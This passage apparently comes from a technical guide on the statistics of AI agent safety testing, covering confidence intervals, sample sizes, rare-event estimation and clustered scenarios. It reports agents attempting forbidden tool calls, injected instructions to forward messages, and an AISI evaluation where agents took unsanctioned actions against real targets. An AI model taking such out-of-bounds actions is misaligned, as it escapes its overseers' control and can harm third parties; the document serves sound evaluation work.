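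Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods by simulation, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. They repeated this five times with different random seeds. The textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often for smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also fell short of their stated coverage. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

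The simulation favored the Bayesian interval because it drew the true rates from exactly the distribution that the interval's prior assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore reran the simulation with true rates from other distributions. The Bayesian intervals then tended to be too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank quickly as the samples grew.

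Also, few of the 100 true rates lay near 0 or 1, where the textbook interval is least reliable, so the 92.5% is an average over mostly moderate rates. With 100 scenarios and a true failure rate of 2%, the textbook interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, and either is fine for describing a stratum. If a decision to release an agent depends on the upper end, there is a good case for Clopper-Pearson, which tends to be too wide rather than too narrow. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, use it for a benchmark that checks whether agents attempt forbidden tool calls in six regulated fields. With no extra safety instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted one in 51% of about 126 infrastructure runs, which gives an interval of roughly 42% to 60%. Those runs cover only seven scenarios in two wordings,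 so the interval for infrastructure scenarios in general would be wider.

### When the agent never fails

An agent with failure rate *p* passes all *n* scenarios with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. As *p* rises, a clean result becomes less likely. The rate at which its probability has dropped to 5% is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

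| Scenarios, all passed | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For 50 scenarios this gives 5.8%, compared with 7.1% in the earlier table, because a one-sided bound puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. Either bound is acceptable if the report states which one it uses.

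EvoRiskBench has 10 cases per cell, so if an agent failed none of the cases in a cell, its true failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 26% (one-sided 95% confidence bound). Agent-SafetyBench has 250 cases per risk category, and the bound for a category with no failures would be 1.2%. A table without intervals would show both results as "0%".

Cartagena and Teixeira do publish the interval. In control runs, where the user asks only for permitted data, Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 attempts, which they report as 0.0% with an interval from 0% to 1% (the upper end is 0.57% before rounding). But the 648 runs come from only 12 control scenarios. For estimating how many other harmless requests would lead to a forbidden call, the relevant sample size is closer to 12 than to 648, and the one-sided upper bound for 12 scenarios with no forbidden calls is 22%.

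The rule of three tempts designers to plan exactly 299 scenarios for a claim of "below 1%". That plan succeeds only if nothing goes wrong in any of them. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has just a 22% chance of passing. Allowing a failure or two makes the test larger but much fairer to a good agent:

| Failures allowed | Scenarios needed to claim "below 1%" | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
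|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

In every row, an agent that fails 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing. Evaluators must choose the row before the test. Suppose they plan 299 scenarios, see one failure, and then add 174 more to try to qualify for the second row. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises to about 7.6%.

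### What a clean result is worth as evidence

Kaur (2026), in the July preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean result should change anyone's mind, which an upper bound does not show. As Kaur points out, the mathematics is elementary and goes back to a 1983 article on the rule of three by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The paper's contribution is to apply that mathematics to the design of safety tests.

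Kaur compares two hypotheses about the failure rate. Under the first it has an elevated value *pᵤ*, and under the second an acceptable value *pₛ*, which is a fraction *r* of the elevated one. Kaur mostly sets *r* to 0.5, on the grounds that a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

Λ = [ (1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ) ]ⁿ

The odds of elevated risk after the test are the prior odds multiplied by Λ, so if Λ is near 1, the evaluators have learned almost nothing from the test.

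If an agent completes 50 scenarios with no failures, the likelihood ratio Λ for a 10% failure rate against a 5% rate is (0.90/0.95)⁵⁰ = 0.067, which turns even odds into about 15 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. For 1% against 0.5%, Λ is 0.78, so an evaluator who gave the higher rate a 50% chance before the test should still give it 44% afterwards.

To reach a chosen likelihood ratio τ, the test needs

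n ≥ ln τ / ln[ (1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ) ] ≈ −ln τ / ( pᵤ(1 − r) )

Kaur derives τ from the losses that wrong decisions would cause. Let *L* be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. Release is worthwhile only if the odds of elevated risk after the test are at most 1/*L*, so τ is 1/*L* divided by the prior odds. If the prior odds are even and releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, τ is 0.01.

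Kaur's table of claims shows how many independent trials each claim requires, with *r* at 0.5.

| Claim after a clean result | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the failure rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of elevated risk are half what they were | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
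| The odds are a tenth of what they were | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds are a hundredth of what they were | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Reading the formula the other way gives a boundary. If *N* is the largest number of trials anyone could feasibly run, a clean result can reach τ only for elevated rates above roughly

−ln τ / ( N(1 − r) )

With 100,000 trials, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000 if the goal is to halve the odds, and about 1 in 11,000 if the goal is to reduce them a hundredfold. Kaur argues that for harms with rates below the boundary, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular category of harm is that rare, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

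Kaur also intends the argument to support benchmarks. AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for a tenfold reduction in the odds if the elevated rate is 1 in 100. Even a result of one failure in 520 would then favor the lower rate, because the elevated rate predicts about five. But if the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, a model with that rate has a 59% chance of passing all 520 requests, so a clean result is weak evidence for the lower rate.

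### How far the argument depends on its assumptions

Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 applies to independent trials. Cartagena and Teixeira planned 17,496 runs and paid about $120 for them, so 100,000 short runs would cost around $700 at that price, but most would repeat the same few scenarios. Writing 100,000 scenarios that differ in ways that matter is far harder, and this difficulty is what limits most strata. Kaur similarly counts a hundred attacks by a human expert as one trial when the expert adapts each attack to the last reply.

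Such a trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose an expert campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and measuring the 90% in practice requires a model that the evaluators already know to be unsafe.

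The boundary also assumes a fixed scoring rule. Evaluators who count every attempted fraudulent payment, as the *LPS-Bench* rule would, will see a higher failure rate than those who count only completed ones, and the higher rate may lie above the boundary. Kaur treats this kind of sensitivity as the way to move a category across it. The price is a different estimand. If no payment can complete without an attempt, a bound on attempts is also a bound on losses, but not a tighter one. Tightening it requires a separate estimate of how often an attempt succeeds. (A grader that raises false alarms inflates the count too, without any gain in information.)

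The choice of alternative hypothesis has the largest effect. With an elevated rate of 1%, reducing the odds of that rate tenfold takes 255 clean scenarios if the acceptable rate is 0.1%, 458 if it is 0.5%, and 2,281 if it is 0.9%. Replacing the two fixed rates with a range of possible rates has an even larger effect. Under the uniform prior of the Beta-posterior interval, 50 clean scenarios reduce the odds that the failure rate exceeds 1% from 99:1 to about 1.5:1, a 66-fold reduction. In the comparison of 1% with 0.5%, the same data reduced the odds by less than a third. The reduction is larger under the uniform prior because that prior gives most of its weight to rates such as 30% or 60%, which 50 clean scenarios easily rule out.

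Anyone who cites a likelihood ratio for a clean result therefore has to publish both hypotheses with it. The upper bound doesn't require choosing hypotheses, so it is the better figure to report by default.

Kaur's harm rates are also assumptions, taken from published estimates that the preprint calls sparse. This matters less if designers treat the table's columns as limits. A company can decide that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be unacceptable for high-risk payments without knowing the actual rate, and then read the required number of scenarios from the table.

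### Why there is no single minimum

Designers often want to use the same number of scenarios in every stratum, such as 30 or 50. With 30 scenarios, the margin of error on the failure rate is about 18 percentage points if the agent fails half of them, and the upper bound is 9.5% if it fails none. Thirty scenarios are therefore plenty to discover that an agent is badly unsafe, but far too few to certify a high-risk stratum.

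The number follows from the claim:

| What the evaluators want to claim about one stratum | Independent scenarios |
|---|---|
| "If the failure rate were 10% or more, we would probably (95%) have seen a failure" | 29 |
| "The failure rate is below 5%", with no failures | 59 |
| "The failure rate is about 20%, give or take 10 points" | 62 |
| "The failure rate is about 20%, give or take 5 points" | 246 |
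| "The failure rate is below 1%", with no failures | 299 |
| "The failure rate is below 1%", with one failure allowed | 473 |
| "The failure rate is below 0.1%", with no failures | 2,995 |

Showing that one agent is safer than another requires a separate sample-size calculation and usually more scenarios than a claim about either agent alone.

Different strata in one evaluation can support different claims. Requiring 299 scenarios in each of the 24 cells would take 7,176 in total. It makes more sense to require the strict bound only in cases where a single failure would be serious, and to report a wide interval for the other cells. If the evaluators can run only 20 scenarios in a high-risk cell, they should still publish the 14% upper bound that zero failures would give.

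### Estimating failures too rare to count

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million by counting failures takes about three million failure-free trials. Researchers have tried to reduce this number by extrapolating from failures that are easier to measure, or by changing the sampling so that failures occur more often. Both methods add an assumption that researchers can only partly check using the evaluation itself.

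*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. Each query has its own probability of producing the bad behavior, just as each scenario has its own failure rate. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The method measures these probabilities in the small test and projects how the highest one grows as the number of queries increases.

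To illustrate the projection, suppose that among 1,000 test scenarios, the riskiest 1% have failure rates of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have failure rates of at least 1%. The negative natural logarithms of those rates are 6.91 and 4.61, so looking at a group one tenth the size multiplied the logarithm by two thirds. If that pattern continues, the next values are 3.07 and 2.05, so the worst scenario in 10,000 would have a failure rate of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. Jones and colleagues estimate the pattern by fitting a line to the ten highest values in the test.

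Tests of the method mostly used models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and queries that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. Forecasts of the highest risk among up to 90,000 queries, based on samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. To keep costs down, the tests usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer. An agent can pay a fraudulent invoice through many sequences of steps, so evaluators would instead have to estimate each scenario's rate from repeated runs.

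The forecasts add the assumption that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data. They also require test queries from the same distribution as deployment queries. Jones and colleagues warn that the two distributions can differ if attackers adapt to the model. For example, a line fitted to old kinds of invoice fraud would not cover a new kind.

The alternative, importance sampling, makes failures more common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations. They sample answers from that version and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it:

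estimate = average of [ harmful (1 or 0) × probability under original model / probability under unsafe version ]

If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each harmful answer it gives counts as a thousandth. Fifty harmful answers in 500 samples then give an estimated rate for the original of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues applied this to 313 harmful requests and five small open models. Their estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling with 10,000 answers per request, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because 10,000 ordinary samples contain only about one example of a 1-in-10,000 event.

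Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial agents usually lack. It also requires that the unsafe version fail in all the ways the original can. Suppose an agent leaks passwords equally often through phishing pages and forwarded emails, but the unsafe version almost never forwards email. Most estimates will then be about half the true rate, and the sample will not show that they are too low.

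Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address this weakness by training the altered model in steps and holding it back whenever a few samples start to dominate the weighted average. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For the simplest type of event, whether particular tokens appear in the text, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below 1 in 10 million. In the tests on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of the estimates for such events fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is good accuracy for 128 samples per estimate, but an estimate could still be 1 in 10 million when the true probability is 1 in 100 million.

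Splitting, a third technique, leaves the model unchanged. It breaks a rare failure into more common stages and multiplies their probabilities. If an agent opens a phishing page in 1 of 10 runs, starts filling in the form in 1 of 10 of those, and submits a password in 1 of 10 of those, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000. Evaluators could estimate the rate at each stage from a few hundred runs, provided they can restart the agent from a saved state. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses such a chain of stages for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a related method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They periodically shift samples towards partial answers that look likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal representations. Splitting reduces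 the number of runs needed only if evaluators can recognize the right intermediate stages, so it doesn't help with a failure that has no warning signs.

Importance sampling and splitting reduce the number of runs needed for each scenario, but not the number of scenarios needed. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. Even a very accurate estimate for the original wording could therefore be almost useless for predicting how the model responds when a user asks in different words.

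## Repeated runs and related scenarios

Many evaluations run each scenario five or ten times, or include ten variants of one idea. A sample size calculated for independent scenarios, such as 246 for a margin of 5 points, is then too small. The more strongly the results of repeated runs and related scenarios agree, the larger the sample needs to be.

### Two sources of variance

A stratum's estimated failure rate varies because the agent behaves differently from run to run and fails some scenarios more often than others. Milletarì and Kundu derive a formula that separates these two sources of variation. They write it for success rates, but it is identical for failure rates.

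Let ρ be a scenario's failure probability, which has mean μ and variance τ² across all scenarios of the kind. The test has *M* scenarios, and the agent runs each one *N* times. The formula assumes that the *M* scenarios are independent draws from that population.

For a single scenario, the observed failure rate over *N* runs has variance ρ(1 − ρ)/N. The average of this over all scenarios is E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N, where E stands for the average. Drawing a different scenario would also change ρ itself, which adds τ². Averaging over *M* independent scenarios then divides the sum by *M*:

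Var = ( τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N ) / M

The standard error is the square root of this variance. With one run per scenario, the sum in the brackets equals μ(1 − μ), and the formula becomes the usual one for independent scenarios.

Suppose an agent fails half of its runs on one in five invoice scenarios and never fails on the others. The mean failure rate is 10%, τ² is 0.2 × 0.5² − 0.1² = 0.04, and E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

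| Design | Total runs | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, one run each | 100 | (0.04 + 0.05) / 100 = 0.0009 | 3.0 points |
| 100 scenarios, five runs each | 500 | (0.04 + 0.01) / 100 = 0.0005 | 2.2 points |
| 100 scenarios, unlimited runs | – | 0.04 / 100 = 0.0004 | 2.0 points |
| 500 scenarios, one run each | 500 | (0.04 + 0.05) / 500 = 0.00018 | 1.3 points |

Adding 400 runs on the same 100 scenarios reduces the standard error from 3.0 points to 2.2. If those runs cover 400 new scenarios instead, it falls to 1.3, which no number of repeats on the original 100 could achieve.

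Evaluators can estimate the standard error by taking the standard deviation of the *M* scenarios' observed failure rates and dividing it by √M. The result already includes both sources of variance. The common mistake is to treat every run as a separate scenario. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 0.073 from the correct calculation and 0.025 from the mistaken one. Adding more runs per task shrinks the mistaken figure further, even though there are still only 20 tasks.

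### When repeats are worth buying

If new scenarios cost nothing to write, evaluators who want a population failure rate should never repeat one. In practice a good scenario can cost far more than a run. If it costs *c* times as much, the best number of runs per scenario is about

N = √( c × E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / τ² )

For the invoice scenarios, if writing one costs as much as 20 runs, this gives √(20 × 0.05 / 0.04) = 5.

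Repeated runs have quickly diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. Even unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds. Miller advises stopping once the remaining run-to-run variance is much smaller than the variance between questions.

Repeated runs are more useful for some other purposes. If evaluators want to estimate the failure rate on only the fixed scenarios in the test, τ² drops out of the standard error, and 100 invoice scenarios with five runs each give a standard error of 1.0 point. Evaluators also need at least two runs per scenario to estimate the two variances separately. They may want to run a scenario with very severe consequences many times because its own failure rate matters.

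Repeated runs also help when comparing two agents on the same scenarios. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the variance between questions and between runs for many pairs of language models. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variance between questions cancels out in the difference between their scores. The remaining variance is typically mostly run-to-run noise, which averaging over repeats can reduce.

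Miller advises against replacing repeated runs with a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In a one-word true-or-false test whose success probabilities are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A score based on one run per question is therefore as noisy as before, and repeats no longer reduce the noise. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, because it changes how the model behaves. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average would rise from 67% to 75%.

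### Scenarios that fail together

Different scenarios can also overlap in what they test. Ten invoice scenarios from one template might differ in supplier and amount but all use the same trick, a sender's address that is one letter off. An agent that checks bank details against the supplier list will probably pass all ten, and one that doesn't may fail most.

A shared environment has a similar effect. If the simulated mailbox has a faulty search tool, the fault affects every scenario that uses the mailbox. Evaluators may also paste the same attack text, such as a hidden instruction to forward all messages, into 30 otherwise unrelated tasks. An agent that has learned to ignore that wording will look safe in all 30.

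Such groups are clusters. If each has *m* scenarios, the variance of the estimated failure rate is larger than for independent scenarios by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ_c

Here ρ_c is the correlation within clusters, not the failure probability ρ. When ρ_c is 0, two scenarios from the same cluster are no more likely to have the same result than any other two, and when it is 1, they always have the same result. The effective sample size is the number of scenarios divided by the design effect.

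Suppose 20 templates have 10 variants each and ρ_c is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 scenarios give about as much precision as 54 independent ones. Writing more variants would add little, because even unlimited variants of 20 templates would be equivalent to only 20/0.3, or about 67, independent scenarios. If the 200 scenarios instead came from 100 templates with two variants each, they would be equivalent to about 154 independent ones.

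OpenAgentSafety built its 356 tasks as variants of 80 seed tasks, an average of about 4.5 per seed. Those counts don't show how strongly results correlate among variants of the same seed. If that correlation were 0.3, the 356 tasks would provide about as much information as 175 independent tasks.

Repeated runs of one scenario are also a cluster. By the variance formula, their correlation is τ² / (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]), which is 0.04/0.09 = 0.44 for the invoice scenarios. With five runs per scenario, the design effect is 2.8, so the 500 runs give the same precision as 180 scenarios run once each.

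Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, found a correlation between runs of 0.21 across 100 combinations of model and task. Khurdi tested nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems, with 8 to 32 runs per task, and looked for damage by comparing the database before and after each run. Khurdi also cites a correlation of 0.48 from ClawsBench, another benchmark for workplace agents. Five runs of one task would be worth about 2.7 independent observations at the lower value and 1.7 at the higher one. As Khurdi points out, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the ClawsBench figure is based on graded scores and Khurdi's on yes-or-no damage. Khurdi's figure also includes differences between models as well as between tasks.

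### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators don't have to guess the correlation if they have the results. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which estimates the effect of the clusters directly:

SE = √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) ]² ) / n

Here s_ic is 1 if the agent fails scenario *i* in cluster *c* and 0 if it passes, s̄ is the overall failure rate, and *n* is the number of scenarios. For each cluster, the inner sum is the number of failures minus the number expected at the overall rate. If failures are concentrated in a few clusters, these differences are large and so is the standard error.

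Suppose an agent fails 40 of the 200 template scenarios, an average of two per template. It fails 8 of the 10 variants for three templates, 2 of the 10 for eight templates, and none for the other nine. These counts differ from the average by 6, 0 and −2, and the squared differences sum to 3 × 36 + 8 × 0 + 9 × 4 = 144. The standard error is √144 / 200 = 6.0 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 8% to 32%. Treating the scenarios as independent would give a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval of 14% to 26%.

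Miller measured the difference on three question-and-answer tests with Anthropic's models in 2024.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 text passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in 10 languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 text passages | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 corresponds to a design effect of 9.3, so DROP's 9,622 questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. The MGSM ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. These benchmarks don't test agents, and results on variants of a tool-using scenario may be more or less correlated than results on translations. The ratios range from 1.10 to 3.05, which is a good reason to calculate the ratio for each evaluation instead of borrowing one from another.

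The clustered standard error tends to be too small when there are few clusters. Twenty templates are on the low side, and five would be far too few.

The bootstrap is an alternative that also works for complicated statistics, provided it resamples whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses it to test whether fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies, such as its willingness to accept being shut down. Two of the three test sets have 30 questions with six paraphrases each. Kaplan treats the 30 questions, not the 180 paraphrases, as the independent units. Each bootstrap sample draws 30 questions with replacement, along with all their paraphrases, and the spread of results over many samples gives the interval.

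Neither method helps when the agent never fails. If it passes all 200 template scenarios, the data can't show how strongly failures cluster, so evaluators have to assume a correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size of 54 gives a one-sided upper bound of about 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for 200 independent scenarios. Counting each template once is more cautious and gives 14%. The likelihood ratio that Kaur uses also weakens. For a failure rate of 1% against 0.5%, it is 0.37 after 200 independent trials without a failure, but only 0.76 after 54.

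### When every task meets every attack

Many security tests use a crossed design, in which evaluators combine every task with every attack. They need only 30 tasks and 10 attack texts to make 300 different scenarios, but each scenario belongs to two clusters. It shares its task with nine other scenarios and its attack text with 29.

The variance of the overall failure rate then has three parts:

Var = (variance between tasks)/T + (variance between attacks)/A + (remaining variance)/(T × A)

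where *T* is the number of tasks and *A* the number of attacks. Suppose the failure rate is 20%, so a single result has variance 0.16. Of this, 0.03 comes from differences between tasks, 0.05 from differences between attacks, and 0.08 from everything else.

| How the evaluators treat the 300 results | Standard error |
|---|---|
| As independent | 2.3 points |
| Clustered by task only | 3.6 points |
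| Clustered by attack only | 7.3 points |
| Clustered by task and attack | 7.9 points |

Clustering by task alone misses most of the uncertainty because every task uses the same ten attacks. If those attacks are unusually weak, the agent will look too safe on every task. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce the standard error only to 7.5 points, while doubling the number of attacks would reduce it to 6.0. The standard error of 3.6 points from clustering by task alone would be right only for a claim about these ten attacks.

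Two-way clustering adds the variance clustered by task to the variance clustered by attack, then subtracts the ordinary variance because both already include it. The corresponding bootstrap resamples tasks and attacks separately, with replacement, and keeps the results for every pairing of a drawn task with a drawn attack. With only ten attacks, either method gives a rough interval.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests how well models resist prompts designed to get around their safeguards. It lists the attacks, the underlying requests, the graders and several other parts of the process as sources of variance. MLCommons intends to use measurements of this variance to decide what to sample more widely in later versions.

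### Error bars that count only reruns

A simple way to get an error bar is to run the whole evaluation several times and see how much the score changes. This captures only run-to-run noise and, as Wang points out, ignores the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found this kind of error bar in several well-known benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks for agents. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models under six harnesses. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard, but the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs once they also reflected the choice of tasks and harness. In its GPT-5 system card, which Messing quotes, OpenAI also resamples only the attempts at each problem and acknowledges that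 its intervals can be too tight.

Ordinary standard errors account for variation between test items, but they can still be too small because they leave out variation from prompt wording and the choice of AI judge. In Messing's analyses of safety and political-ideology ratings, they were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included these sources, so the corrected intervals were about 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide.

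A larger test can make a confidence interval less reliable when one judge scores every item with one prompt wording. Messing had three AI judges use five prompt wordings to score 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A simulation based on these scores then compared tests of different sizes, with the average over all three judges and five wordings as the target. With one judge and one wording, the nominal 95% intervals had reasonable coverage at 100 pairs but contained the target only 78% of the time at 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the result for that particular judge and wording.

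Some of the gap arises because Messing's intervals also allow for judges and prompts that the evaluators didn't use. Messing notes that this makes them too wide for claims about only a fixed panel. A developer who wants to know how one agent performs in one harness on 89 fixed tasks can reasonably use the rerun interval, but it is misleading as evidence about similar tasks or about the same model in another product.

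### What counts as one observation

A test's failure rate can vary greatly depending on whether evaluators count prompts, responses, runs or individual actions. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%), with five responses to each prompt. If one bad response was enough to fail a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were bad, or 0.2% to 1.2%. Counting responses adds no new prompts, so the sample size for a claim about other prompts is still 328.

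The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed a more recent case in August 2026. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, the institute ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets outside the test.

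Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%, Wilson interval 4.5% to 14.4%) contained at least one out-of-bounds action. These runs contained 19 such actions in total, or about 16 per 100 runs. That rate is a valid measure of volume, but it does not mean that 16% of runs went out of bounds, because the affected runs averaged nearly two such actions each.

Even the 8.2% is a pooled rate across seven models, not the failure rate of any particular agent. All 19 actions came from two models, 17 from Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. If the institute had divided its runs evenly among the seven models, those two would have had about 35 runs between them and a combined failure rate of 29%. The interval is also of little use for predicting results on other cybersecurity tests. All 122 runs belonged to one evaluation, on two versions of a simulated network, so the sample size for generalizing to other tests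 is closer to 2 than to 122.

### Failure rates over several runs

An average failure rate doesn't show how often an agent would fail at least once in repeated runs of the same scenario. For a scenario with failure probability ρ, the chance of no failures in *k* independent runs is (1 − ρ)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ. Averaging either chance over the scenarios in a stratum gives the figure for that stratum.

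Applying the formula to the average failure rate gives the wrong answer. The agent with the invoice scenarios fails 10% of the time on average, so the formula gives a 41% chance of at least one failure in five runs of the same scenario. But only one scenario in five can produce a failure, and it does so at least once in five runs with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%. The average over all scenarios is therefore 19%. The 41% would be correct for five different scenarios drawn at random, which is closer to what a company faces over a week of unrelated invoices.

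Estimating these chances from data requires some care. If a scenario has *C* failures in *N* runs, the unbiased estimate of the chance of no failures in *k* runs is the share of all possible groups of *k* observed runs that contain no failure:

(N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

With 3 failures in 10 runs, the unbiased estimate of the chance that *k* = 3 runs all pass is 35/120, or 29%. Cubing the observed pass rate instead gives 0.7³ = 34%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this method's estimates are too high on average. The unbiased formula works only if *k* is no larger than the number of runs, *N*, so three runs can't provide an estimate for *k* = 10.

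The software library *evalpower* calculates these figures from pass and fail counts. Its documentation gives an example in which three combinations of model and task failed in 12 of 32, 4 of 16 and 0 of 16 runs. The average chance of a clean single run is 79%, and the average chance of ten clean runs in a row is 34%. Almost all of that 34% comes from the combination that never failed.

### How often a single run misses a failure

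Khurdi, whose study supplied the methods for *evalpower*, measured how often a single run shows no damage on a task where the model sometimes causes it. Among the 13 model-task combinations that produced damage during development, a single run missed it 80% of the time on average. No combination in the whole study failed on every run.

The 80% figure comes from tasks that Khurdi designed to fail intermittently, so it doesn't show how common such failures are in ordinary work. Each of the 13 combinations had only eight runs. A combination that failed once in eight runs has a miss rate of 87.5%, the highest the study could measure, and combinations that fail much less often would mostly have gone unnoticed. For three models that Khurdi had kept out of development, the miss rate was 57.5% over five combinations, fewer than the eight that the study plan required. Weighting those combinations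 by their number of damaging runs instead of equally gives 49.4%. The plan set a threshold of 50% but didn't make clear which weighting to use, and Khurdi reports both.

These results are consistent with the advice to run many scenarios once each. A single pass over a varied set gives a good estimate of the average failure rate and is often enough to identify a bad agent. The weakest model in Khurdi's study, Llama 3.1 8B, caused damage on 7 of the 20 tasks. If a single run missed each of those failures 80% of the time, one pass over all the tasks would find at least one with probability 1 − 0.8⁷ = 79%.

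A single pass through the tasks is much less useful for an agent that fails on only one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs of that task, so a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time. Evaluators would need to run that task about 18 times to reduce the chance of missing the problem below 5%.

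## How pooled results mislead

Evaluators usually combine the results from all strata into one overall failure rate. This rate depends on how often the agent fails in each stratum and on the weight each stratum gets. It can hide a dangerous stratum. The ranking of two agents can also change with the weights, and an agent that is worse in every stratum can even have the better overall rate.

### The pooled estimate and its variance

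If stratum *h* has weight *w_h* and observed failure rate *p̂_h*, the pooled estimate is

P̂ = Σ_h w_h p̂_h

where the weights add up to 1. If the strata are independent samples and the weights are fixed, its variance is

Var(P̂) = Σ_h w_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

where *n_h* is the number of scenarios in the stratum. If a stratum contains clusters, the square of its clustered standard error replaces p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h. Strata that share attack texts or a faulty simulated mailbox aren't independent, and the formula then usually gives too small a variance.

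Suppose an agent produces these results:

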